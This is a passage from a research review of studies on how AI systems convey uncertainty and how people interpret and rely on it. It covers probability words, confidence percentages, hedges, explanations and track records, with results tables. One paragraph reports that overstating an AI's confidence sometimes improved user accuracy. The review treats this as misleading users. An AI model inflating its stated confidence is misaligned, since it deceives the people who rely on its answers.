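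For most of the other words, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for models, so the models' numbers for these two words are about five points higher on average. Petridis and colleagues warn that this could falsely reassure patients. If a model uses "unlikely" for a slightly higher probability than a patient has in mind, the patient will underestimate the risk of a side effect. The gap may be somewhat larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that is weak. Five points is small compared with the differences between individual human readers.

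The warning rests on the assumption that a model uses the same scale to choose its words as it does to rate them. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a matching word, and then asking separately what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number. Four smaller models were off by more than 26 points, which is more than the average error of 25 they would get by answering 50 every time. The assumption is therefore reasonable for the stronger models but not for the weakest.

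Duan and colleagues studied how well the words a model uses predict whether its answers are right. They drew on psychological research to build a table of what 115 expressions mean to people, then used it to turn the models' hedges into numbers. Those numbers helped predict which answers were right in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that someone who read its hedges in the ordinary way would have trusted its wrong answers slightly more than its right ones.

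They then gave each expression the value that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right. The value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people, and the value for "almost certain" was 0.677, compared with 0.92.

A model can give a normal definition of "very likely" and still attach the phrase to answers that are often wrong. Petridis and colleagues tested the definition. Duan and colleagues tested how models use the phrase, which matters more to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

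But the fitted values are probably not literal success rates. They run from exactly 0 for "likely" to exactly 1 for "absolutely certain", and a literal 0 would mean that GPT-4o was wrong every time it said "likely". Three unrelated expressions also share the value 0.355. This suggests that Duan and colleagues rescaled the values or had few examples of some words. They also gave the model a list of expressions to use, so its hedges may differ from those in an ordinary chat. GPT-4o is also much older than the best models in the other study. The mismatch between meaning and use is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

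### What readers infer from a whole answer

People rarely see a probability word alone. They form an impression of how far to trust an answer from the whole explanation, which may not contain such a word. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared that impression with the model's own confidence.

Their two main experiments involved 301 people in the United States. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Newer models have long since replaced all three. Participants never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. For the trivia questions, they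 asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

The first experiment used the models' default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting the estimates into bands and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so lower is better. They measured discrimination with AUROC, where higher is better. The table also includes the second experiment's results for wording matched to the model's confidence.

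| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

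Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the readers' calibration and the model's the "calibration gap". With default wording it was 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy, but only about 2 for GPT-4o. The "discrimination gap", the difference in AUROC, was large for all three models, between 0.14 and 0.19. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations did little better than chance at telling them apart.

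The choice of questions does not fully explain the overestimates. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the range of model confidence roughly evenly, which made the set harder than usual for GPT-4o. GPT-4o got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. But readers also overestimated PaLM 2's accuracy, which was almost the same on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

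In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation. Each version began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For all three models, readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure".

People also trusted GPT-3.5's answers more when the explanations were long (a median of 115 words) than when they were short (34 words), and they trusted answers with no explanation least. The extra length did not help them spot errors, since the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the hedges without regard to the model's confidence, so the hedges carried no useful information.

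This finding may well apply to later models too, because it concerns how people read. A long, detailed answer can make a reader more confident even if it contains no statement about confidence, so this effect is harder to correct than a badly chosen "likely".

Steyvers and colleagues used a simulation to test whether people would have judged better if the wording had followed the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. Both measures improved for all three models.

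The table somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on those same ratings. For GPT-3.5, the average across all the boundaries they tried was an AUROC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, both still better than with default wording. So three plain phrases conveyed a good part of the information in the model's probabilities.

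The better judgements did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's response, and matched wording did not make them more accurate. Most of them didn't know the subject, so a hedge could lead them to doubt an answer without helping them find the right one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

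### What chatbot users think "confidence" is

Steyvers and colleagues asked explicitly for the probability that an answer was right, so their participants did not have to work out what a confidence figure refers to, as ordinary users do. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied this through interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151. All the participants were in the United States and already used AI.

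The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they interpreted percentages in at least four different ways. The right-hand column below shows what each interpretation would mean for an answer marked "85% confident".

| What the user takes the percentage to be | What the user would then expect |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 85 of 100 such answers are right, but this one could be completely wrong |
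| The share of the answer that is right | Most of this answer is right and a small part of it is wrong |
| The share of the answer that comes from the source | The answer mostly follows the source, which may itself be wrong |
| Proof that the system has checked | There is little need to check again |

Someone who thinks "85% confident" means that 85% of the answer is right expects a few small errors, just as someone who thinks a 30% chance of rain means rain for 30% of the day expects a few showers. Both numbers actually describe an all-or-nothing outcome, which neither person is prepared for. If the question is about a drug dose, the user may assume that the main figure is right and that any mistake is in the details.

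The last reading is probably the most dangerous. One interviewee said that if the system was very confident, "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to. People who read it this way would take a signal meant to help them decide what to check as evidence that someone had already checked. Several interviewees switched between readings in a single conversation, so a survey that asked each person for one definition would miss some of the confusion. The interviews show that these readings exist, but eight young people are too few to establish how common each one is.

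Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained how the system had calculated them. Many wanted sources as well, and treated the confidence figure as a cue to look at the evidence. They admitted they might not open the sources if they were in a hurry.

People rarely ask a chatbot how sure it is, according to Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 adults who used AI at least once a month. The sample was chosen to resemble the US adult population. Nearly all (94.7%) said they checked answers some of the time, while 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. Those who checked mostly looked for more information online, reviewed the chatbot's sources or read what other people had written. Asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the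 two least common methods.

Yet 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday questions. About 81% said they had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the past month, and 95.4% felt at least somewhat able to judge accuracy themselves. These figures are self-reported, and people may well overstate how often they check. The results of the experiment also suggest that people are too confident in their own judgement.

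In the experiment, each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Below it was one of five indicators or nothing at all:

- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
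- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated how accurate answers seemed on a five-point scale. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. The gap should have been much larger if participants had read 85% and 30% as chances of being right and had believed them. There was no sign that percentages had a larger effect than the other formats. Participants may have given the indicators little weight or read them in one of the other ways. Their ratings differed just as little between right and wrong answers, which also averaged 3.77 and 3.62.

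The choice of indicator had a similarly small effect on trust. Labels scored highest, followed by source icons and then percentages, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. The differences were about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, and no indicator differed significantly from showing none.

Once Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no detectable difference to trust, while the answer's correctness made a difference of nearly two standard deviations. The level of confidence still mattered somewhat. Trust fell most when the chatbot had been highly confident and wrong, though part of that drop may be because trust had started higher.

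The small effects may not carry over to everyday use. Participants judged a single screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to think about the indicator. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could learn how often its "high confidence" answers are right, but only if they find out which answers were wrong.

### Official vocabularies and printed ranges

Organisations that issue forecasts faced this problem long before chatbots, and several responded by giving each probability word an official range. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces the US intelligence community's list, and *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) sets out three others, but the four lists do not agree.

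| Organisation | "Likely" | Next stronger term |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence community | 55–80% | "Very likely", 80–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | "Highly likely", over 90% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | "Very likely", 90–95% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 66–100% | "Very likely", 90–100% |

An event with a probability of 85% is "very likely" in a US intelligence report but only "likely" on the other three lists. A reader who has learned one list could therefore misread a document that follows another.

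Most readers never learn the official definitions of words like "likely". Budescu and colleagues, whose work Wintle and colleagues describe, showed people sentences from IPCC climate reports with a link to the official table of definitions. People opened the table only one time in eight. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) concludes from such studies that providing a table helps only slightly. It also reports that readers take high probabilities as lower than intended and low probabilities as higher.

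Printing the range beside the word works better than providing a link. When Budescu and colleagues did this, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 40% of the time, compared with 27% for people who had the link. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from the IPCC's overlapping ranges. "Likely" officially extends to 100%, but many readers would assume it stops where "very likely" begins.

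Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with the US intelligence list, whose ranges don't overlap. They showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writer meant. Some participants saw the official range in brackets, as in "likely (55–80%)", some could open a table, some could hover over the word to see the range, and some had no help. The average overlap between the participant's range and the official one was 66% with brackets and 32% with no help. The table and the hover text didn't make a substantial difference.

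Mandel and Irwin argued that this scoring was unfair. A participant who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, even though that range lies entirely inside the official one. They rescored the data by the share of each participant's range that fell within the official range. The average rose to 82% with brackets, 60% each with the table and the hover text, and 51% with no help. The table and hover text now had a modest benefit, but brackets were still clearly the best.

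Even so, the result for brackets is less impressive than it looks, because participants could see the official range when they answered and, on average, nearly a fifth of the range they gave still lay outside it. Some may have reported their own beliefs about the event. Budescu and colleagues suspected that people's political views could similarly influence how they read climate statements.

People had the most trouble with "unlikely", which had an average overlap of 56%, compared with 67% for "likely". Writers who can choose their wording might do better to say that something will probably not happen and give the figure. Another option is to change the official ranges to match what most people already think the words mean. Wintle and colleagues collected estimates of these meanings from 809 people, and Ho and colleagues had earlier done the same with intelligence analysts.

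None of these tests used answers from an AI system. A chatbot could easily show "likely (55–80%)" so that users don't have to guess the range, but they could still mistake the percentage for the share of the answer that is correct. Gigerenzer and colleagues advise stating what the percentage refers to, as the psychiatrist eventually did. A chatbot might print "of 100 answers marked like this one, about 85 were right". Its developer would first have to measure this on the kind of question the user is asking, because calibration varies by task.

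## Does telling people that an AI is unsure help them rely on it wisely?

People can understand an AI's warning that it is unsure and still make worse decisions because of it. Such warnings usually make people accept fewer of the AI's answers, which improves their results only if the answers they reject are mostly wrong and they have better ones to replace them with. The research consists of experiments on individuals, mostly paid online participants and students, and does not cover organisations.

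### Relying less and relying selectively

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its user, working alone, would get half of any set of these questions right. A user who accepts all of the AI's answers also gets 80 right.

Now suppose a general warning makes the user rely less on the AI but doesn't help them spot its mistakes, so they reject 30 answers at random and answer those questions themselves. The AI is right on 56 of the 70 answers the user still accepts, and the user gets 15 of the other 30 right, so the score falls to 71.

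A signal that picks out the doubtful answers can do better. If a system gets 80 of 100 questions right and flags 30 answers, of which 12 are right, then 68 of the other 70 are right. A user who rejects the flagged answers and gets half of those questions right scores 83. But questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. If the user gets only 30% of the flagged questions right, the score is 77, which is lower than the 80 from accepting every answer.

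| What the user does | Right answers from the AI | Right answers from the user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects 30 at random | 56 | 15 | 71 |
| Rejects the 30 flagged, gets half of them right | 68 | 15 | 83 |
| Rejects the 30 flagged, gets 30% of them right | 68 | 9 | 77 |

Rejecting the flagged answers improves accuracy only if the user would get more than 40% of those questions right, because the AI is right on 12 of the 30. The flag in this example is also unusually good. It catches 18 of the 20 errors, and its AUROC of 0.875 is slightly above the range that Yona and colleagues found in published results.

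The situation in the last row of the table occurs in practice. When participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues overruled the model, they were right less often than the model would have been. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a similar result from Zhang and colleagues. Participants in that study did use confidence scores to decide which advice to accept, but their decisions were no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

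The usefulness of a warning also depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer has the right one. A user who reversed all 30 flagged answers would score 86. Several of the experiments below use questions with two options, so they may make warnings look more useful than they would be for open questions.

### Hedges at random and hedges on errors

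Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could use other sources, including the web.

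| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure.

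Accuracy probably rose because the AI was right only half the time, while people without it were right 74% of the time, so almost any reduction in reliance on it would help. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges could not have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

A comparison within the first-person group supports this explanation. People in this group got 75.7% right when the AI's answer had a hedge and 73.6% when it did not, and the difference was not significant. The hedges seem to have made them warier of the whole system rather than of particular answers. They were also less willing to use the system again. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the same wariness could easily have lowered their scores.

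Poelitz and colleagues tested what happens when the hedges do carry information. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, picks one from a set of 24. The person can see the target pattern but not the piece that the AI picked. In the study, 210 people in the UK took that person's side, read the AI's message and chose whether to accept the move. There were five versions:

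| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

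With the original message alone, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedges on known errors made them much more selective. But a real system's errors aren't known in advance, so the fourth row, where the hedges followed the model's uncertainty, is the realistic test. Compared with the description alone, these hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of right moves by more than 18. The model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on these moves, so the hedges were no better placed than Kim and colleagues' random ones. This time they did more harm than good, because they led to more additional rejections of right moves than of wrong ones, even though most of the moves were wrong.

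The precise description worked better than the realistic hedges, although it included no expression of doubt. People could see from it what the AI had done and compare that with what they had asked for. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones.

Even when hedges appeared only on known errors, people also accepted fewer of the correct moves, which had no hedges. This mattered little in the study because the AI got only 36% of moves right. If it had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted its moves at the same rates, they would have made the correct choice about 72% of the time with these hedges and 71% with the description alone. This is a rough estimate, because people would probably accept more moves from a better AI. The participants also had no stake in their choices, which did not affect the recorded game.

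### Confidence labels that point the wrong way

Some uncertainty signals encourage people to trust wrong answers, which is worse than a random hedge that gives no information. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles, while people working alone in an earlier pilot were right about 26% of the time.

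Fregosi and colleagues call a label "calibrated" if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and "miscalibrated" if it was the other way round. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration in the usual sense. Advice with a "calibrated" label raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over people's initial answers, compared with 2 points for advice with a "miscalibrated" label.

Misleading labels did harm mainly by causing people to ignore good advice. Most people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer if it was labelled high-confidence, but kept their own if it was labelled low-confidence. People whose first answer was right usually kept it, even when the AI gave a different answer labelled high-confidence.

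The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of good labels. It compared labels that were always helpful with labels that were always misleading, and no group received the AI's advice without labels. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

An accurate signal doesn't necessarily lead to the best decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This could happen when people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. But overstating the AI's confidence would mean misleading users for their own benefit, and Fregosi and colleagues warn that it could backfire where the stakes are high.

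### The same words from a different system

To use hedges well, a developer would need to know how much a given phrase reduces reliance. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *REL-A.I.* that the effect depends on the system's other answers, its manner and the subject.

In three experiments with 50 participants each, people played a trivia game with several AI agents. For each question, they saw only the opening of the agent's answer, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", and had to decide from that wording whether to rely on the hidden answer or look up the correct one later. Relying on a right answer gained points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored zero.

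In the first, one agent used only highly and moderately confident phrases, while the other used only moderately confident and doubtful ones. People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57.4% when the doubtful one did. The difference was largest for "I'm pretty sure it's...", which people relied on about 20% more often when the doubtful agent used it. The phrase sounds more confident next to "it could be" than next to "I'm certain".

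People also relied more on "I'm happy to help! I believe the answer is B" than on "I believe the answer is B", although the friendly greeting has no bearing on whether B is right. They relied more on the same phrases in mathematics than in law or philosophy.

A phrase that works well in one product may not work in another, and its effect could change if an update makes the system's other answers more confident. The average difference was a modest five points, though, and the phrase itself mattered far more. People relied on the confident agent's strongest phrases 95.2% of the time and on the doubtful agent's weakest ones 9.6% of the time.

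### Does it matter why the AI is unsure?

An AI can be unsure because the outcome depends partly on chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the system lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The distinction should matter to a user who is deciding whether to override the AI. Chance affects the user's own estimate just as much, so it is no reason to reject the AI's estimate. But if the AI lacks knowledge, the user may have it. A sensible user would therefore usually discount the AI's advice more for lack of knowledge than for chance.

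Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty in an AI's estimates. Eighty people estimated the prices of 12 houses, then saw a price range from a simulated AI and could revise their estimates. The ranges varied from 3% to 90% either side of the AI's estimate. Half learned that the width reflected "data uncertainty", meaning unpredictable variation in prices. The others learned that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty", meaning the AI had seen too few similar houses. All participants had passed a test on the concept.

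The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the middle of the AI's range. People moved less when the range was wider, which was appropriate because the simulated AI's errors grew with the width. They also moved much less when their first estimate was already inside the range. The stated reason for the uncertainty made no significant difference. Reliance fell somewhat faster with width when the reason was lack of knowledge, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

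Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, reached a different conclusion in a study of 240 people who predicted health insurance costs. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with showing none, but showing uncertainty from chance reduced it more.

The two results conflict, and the non-significant tendency in the housing study is in the opposite direction. The tasks differed, and with only 40 people in each group, Holstein and colleagues could have missed a real difference. If the insurance result holds up, people make the distinction the wrong way round, since they discount the AI's advice most when they are least likely to do better themselves.

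Their behaviour may be defensible, because what an AI treats as chance includes facts missing from its data, such as an unusual feature of a particular house. A user who can see that feature has good reason to override the AI. But users can't tell from a label such as "data uncertainty" whether the missing facts are available to anyone.

The hedges in the medical experiment differ in a similar way. The first-person "I'm not sure" places the doubt in the system, while the impersonal "it's not clear" places it in the subject. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. First-person hedges reduced overall agreement with the system more than impersonal hedges did. But impersonal hedges lowered agreement more on the answers that contained them, from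 84.7% to 70.9%, compared with 79.5% to 73.4% for first-person hedges. So this experiment doesn't settle which kind of doubt people take more seriously.

### Numbers, colours and explanations

Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations raised people's trust in an answer without helping them spot errors, so showing a probability alone might be safer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with probabilities alone among university students, who chose the missing panel of a pattern in each of ten visual puzzles. The AI was right on six. The researchers measured "error recovery", the share of the AI's wrong answers that students rejected and replaced with the right one.

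Students who saw an explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw a probability for each option recovered from 37.5%. But each group had only 20 people, and the variation across the four kinds of AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw different errors, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a specialised puzzle-solving network produced the probabilities.

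The students who saw probabilities also accepted fewer of the AI's right answers, 75.8% compared with 84.2% for those who didn't see them. This cancelled out much of the benefit, and they scored 60.5% overall, compared with about 57% for the others.

The order reversed when 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 made all the predictions and was again right on six of ten.

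| Help on the LSAT questions | Accepted right answers | Recovered from errors | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the AI's explanation scored significantly higher than every other group, and were the only group that scored above the AI's 60%. The evidence on error recovery is less certain. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistics for recovery as for overall scores, so one set is probably a copying error.

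One plausible reason for the reversal is that readers can check a verbal argument step by step but find a verbal description of a visual pattern hard to follow. Another is that the probabilities were worse on the LSAT questions, where ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The students were therefore right not to find the numbers useful. These experiments don't support a general rule that numbers are safer than explanations.

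The results suggest that people leave useful information unused. Cohen and colleagues later applied a simple rule to the visual puzzles that accepted the AI's answer if the AI's top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have scored 69.5%, nine percentage points more than the students who had seen the same probabilities. The calculation was retrospective and used a small sample, so the real advantage may be smaller.

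A signal can also help by showing people where else to look. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to choose replies to customers' emails from eight templates that an AI had ranked. Some saw a decimal score beside each template and others saw a traffic light. For two of the emails, the AI had ranked the right template second.

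On one of these emails, the top two scores were 0.50 and 0.24, shown as yellow and red lights. The right answer had the red light, and 84% of the traffic-light group chose it, compared with 96% of those who saw numbers. On the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. There, 88% of the traffic-light group chose correctly, compared with 66% of those who saw numbers, perhaps because two equal lights prompted people to compare the templates. Two emails are far too few to show which format is better, and there was no group without a signal. But the results illustrate how the cut-off between two colours can hide a close alternative or draw attention to it.

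### An answer in place of "I don't know"

The experiments so far mostly required participants to give an answer. Outside the laboratory, people can say they don't know, which signals uncertainty to whoever asked. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that access to an AI nearly eliminated this response.

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong. In the first four experiments, participants could ask for the AI's answer. In the fifth, it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost the same amount for each wrong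 one.

The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money at stake, without AI | No money at stake, with AI | Money at stake, without AI | Money at stake, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with the AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's wrong answers when they would have known or guessed the right ones without it. People with the AI were also much more confident. In the second experiment, their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

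Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked for the AI's advice less often and were right more often when they had access to the AI, but they still rarely declined to answer. In the third experiment, people without the AI would have lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions, and people with it about 36 cents.

The participants didn't know that the advice was usually wrong, so its errors don't rule out sensible delegation, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has reason to trust one about films, and newer models got most of these questions right when the researchers tried them. The low scores reflect the choice of questions, so they don't show how AI affects accuracy in general. The fall in "I don't know" responses is more informative because it shows how little of their own doubt people expressed once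 an answer was available.

The experiments did not include hedged advice, so they don't show whether an AI that admitted doubt would make its users more willing to do the same. When the AI's advice carries no sign of doubt, anyone who relies on its user for an answer can get a confident statement from a person who, without the AI, might have said that they didn't know.

### The system's record on similar cases

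A developer can check how often a model was right on similar past cases instead of relying on the confidence it reports. This local track record has a clear meaning because it is a measured frequency, and it can be low even when the reported confidence is high. It requires past cases with known outcomes and a sensible definition of "similar".

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people who guessed whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI predicted incomes from facts such as age, education and working hours, and was right 80% of the time. To produce the track record, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes. It grouped similar people together and calculated how often the AI had been right for each group. Participants saw a line such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

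Each participant judged 40 people after ten practice rounds, and learned after every decision whether it was right.

| Help | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and the record on similar people | 81.5% |

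The groups that saw confidence scores or local records did significantly better than the group without AI, but the other two groups did not. A general accuracy figure doesn't show people which predictions to reject.

The local record was no better than the ordinary confidence score, and the gains from both were small. Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%. The confidence group beat that by one case in 40, and the local-record group by less than one. The conditions were also favourable, with a two-option question and immediate feedback, which users of most AI systems rarely get.

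Both signals also misled people when the figures were wrong. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight errors had low figures and four had high ones. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who saw either signal accepted fewer of the errors with low figures and more of those with high figures. The local record seemed to mislead slightly less than the confidence score, but the difference was not significant.

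People may learn something from an AI's track record and still not use it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI advised participants on whether someone was over or under 21. Its "over 21" advice was right 73.3% of the time and its "under 21" advice 80.0%. Some participants received information about these rates. On average, they estimated that "over 21" advice was right 70.9% of the time, which was closer to the truth than the other participants' estimate of 65.1%. But they estimated only 62.2% for "under 21" advice, wrongly believing it was the less accurate of the two. They also followed the AI's advice in much the same way as participants who had no such information.

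*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless makes a stronger case for local records than the earlier *Beyond Predictions*, which reports an experiment on members of the public guessing incomes. The later paper uses a study with the same number of participants and the same comparison to make recommendations for physicians. Its abstract describes the local record as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". In the earlier paper, people who saw the record accepted more of those errors than people who saw the prediction alone. A hospital that read only the later abstract might choose a local record for the kind of case in which the record had misled people.

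## Does an AI's expressed doubt make people check its answers?

A user who doubts an AI's answer may look it up, reject it and guess, or accept it because checking would take too long. Agreement with the AI doesn't show that a user skipped checking, since those who look up a correct answer should also end up agreeing with it.

Researchers therefore have to record verification separately, for example by counting searches and clicks on sources. Asking people whether they check answers isn't enough, because they can easily overstate how often they do. In Warren and colleagues' survey, nearly all respondents said they checked answers at least some of the time. The studies described here concern individuals rather than organisations.

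### Marking the whole answer, each step or each word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured both. They recruited 192 people in the United States who had a degree but didn't work in medicine. Each person got eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. Before deciding, they could open links in the AI's answer or search Google in a panel on the same screen.

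The answers were the same for everyone, but the 48 people in each group saw a different display of uncertainty. One group saw none. For the other three, the researchers produced the display as follows:

- For the whole answer, they asked the model to state a percentage, and showed its uncertainty as a red bar.
- For each reasoning step, they had the model split its answer into a central claim and a list of arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each. They adjusted these figures with a published calibration method and showed the result as a diagram of connected boxes.
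- For each word, they took the geometric mean of its token probabilities and subtracted it from 1, so a mean of 0.6 gave an uncertainty of 40%. The more uncertain the word, the darker the red behind it.

| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Gave the right answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
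| Said they had relied on the AI | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

People who saw the step-by-step diagram checked the AI's answers much less than people who saw no uncertainty display. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Both groups agreed with the AI about equally often, so measuring agreement alone would have missed this effect. Neither of the other displays clearly changed how much people checked.

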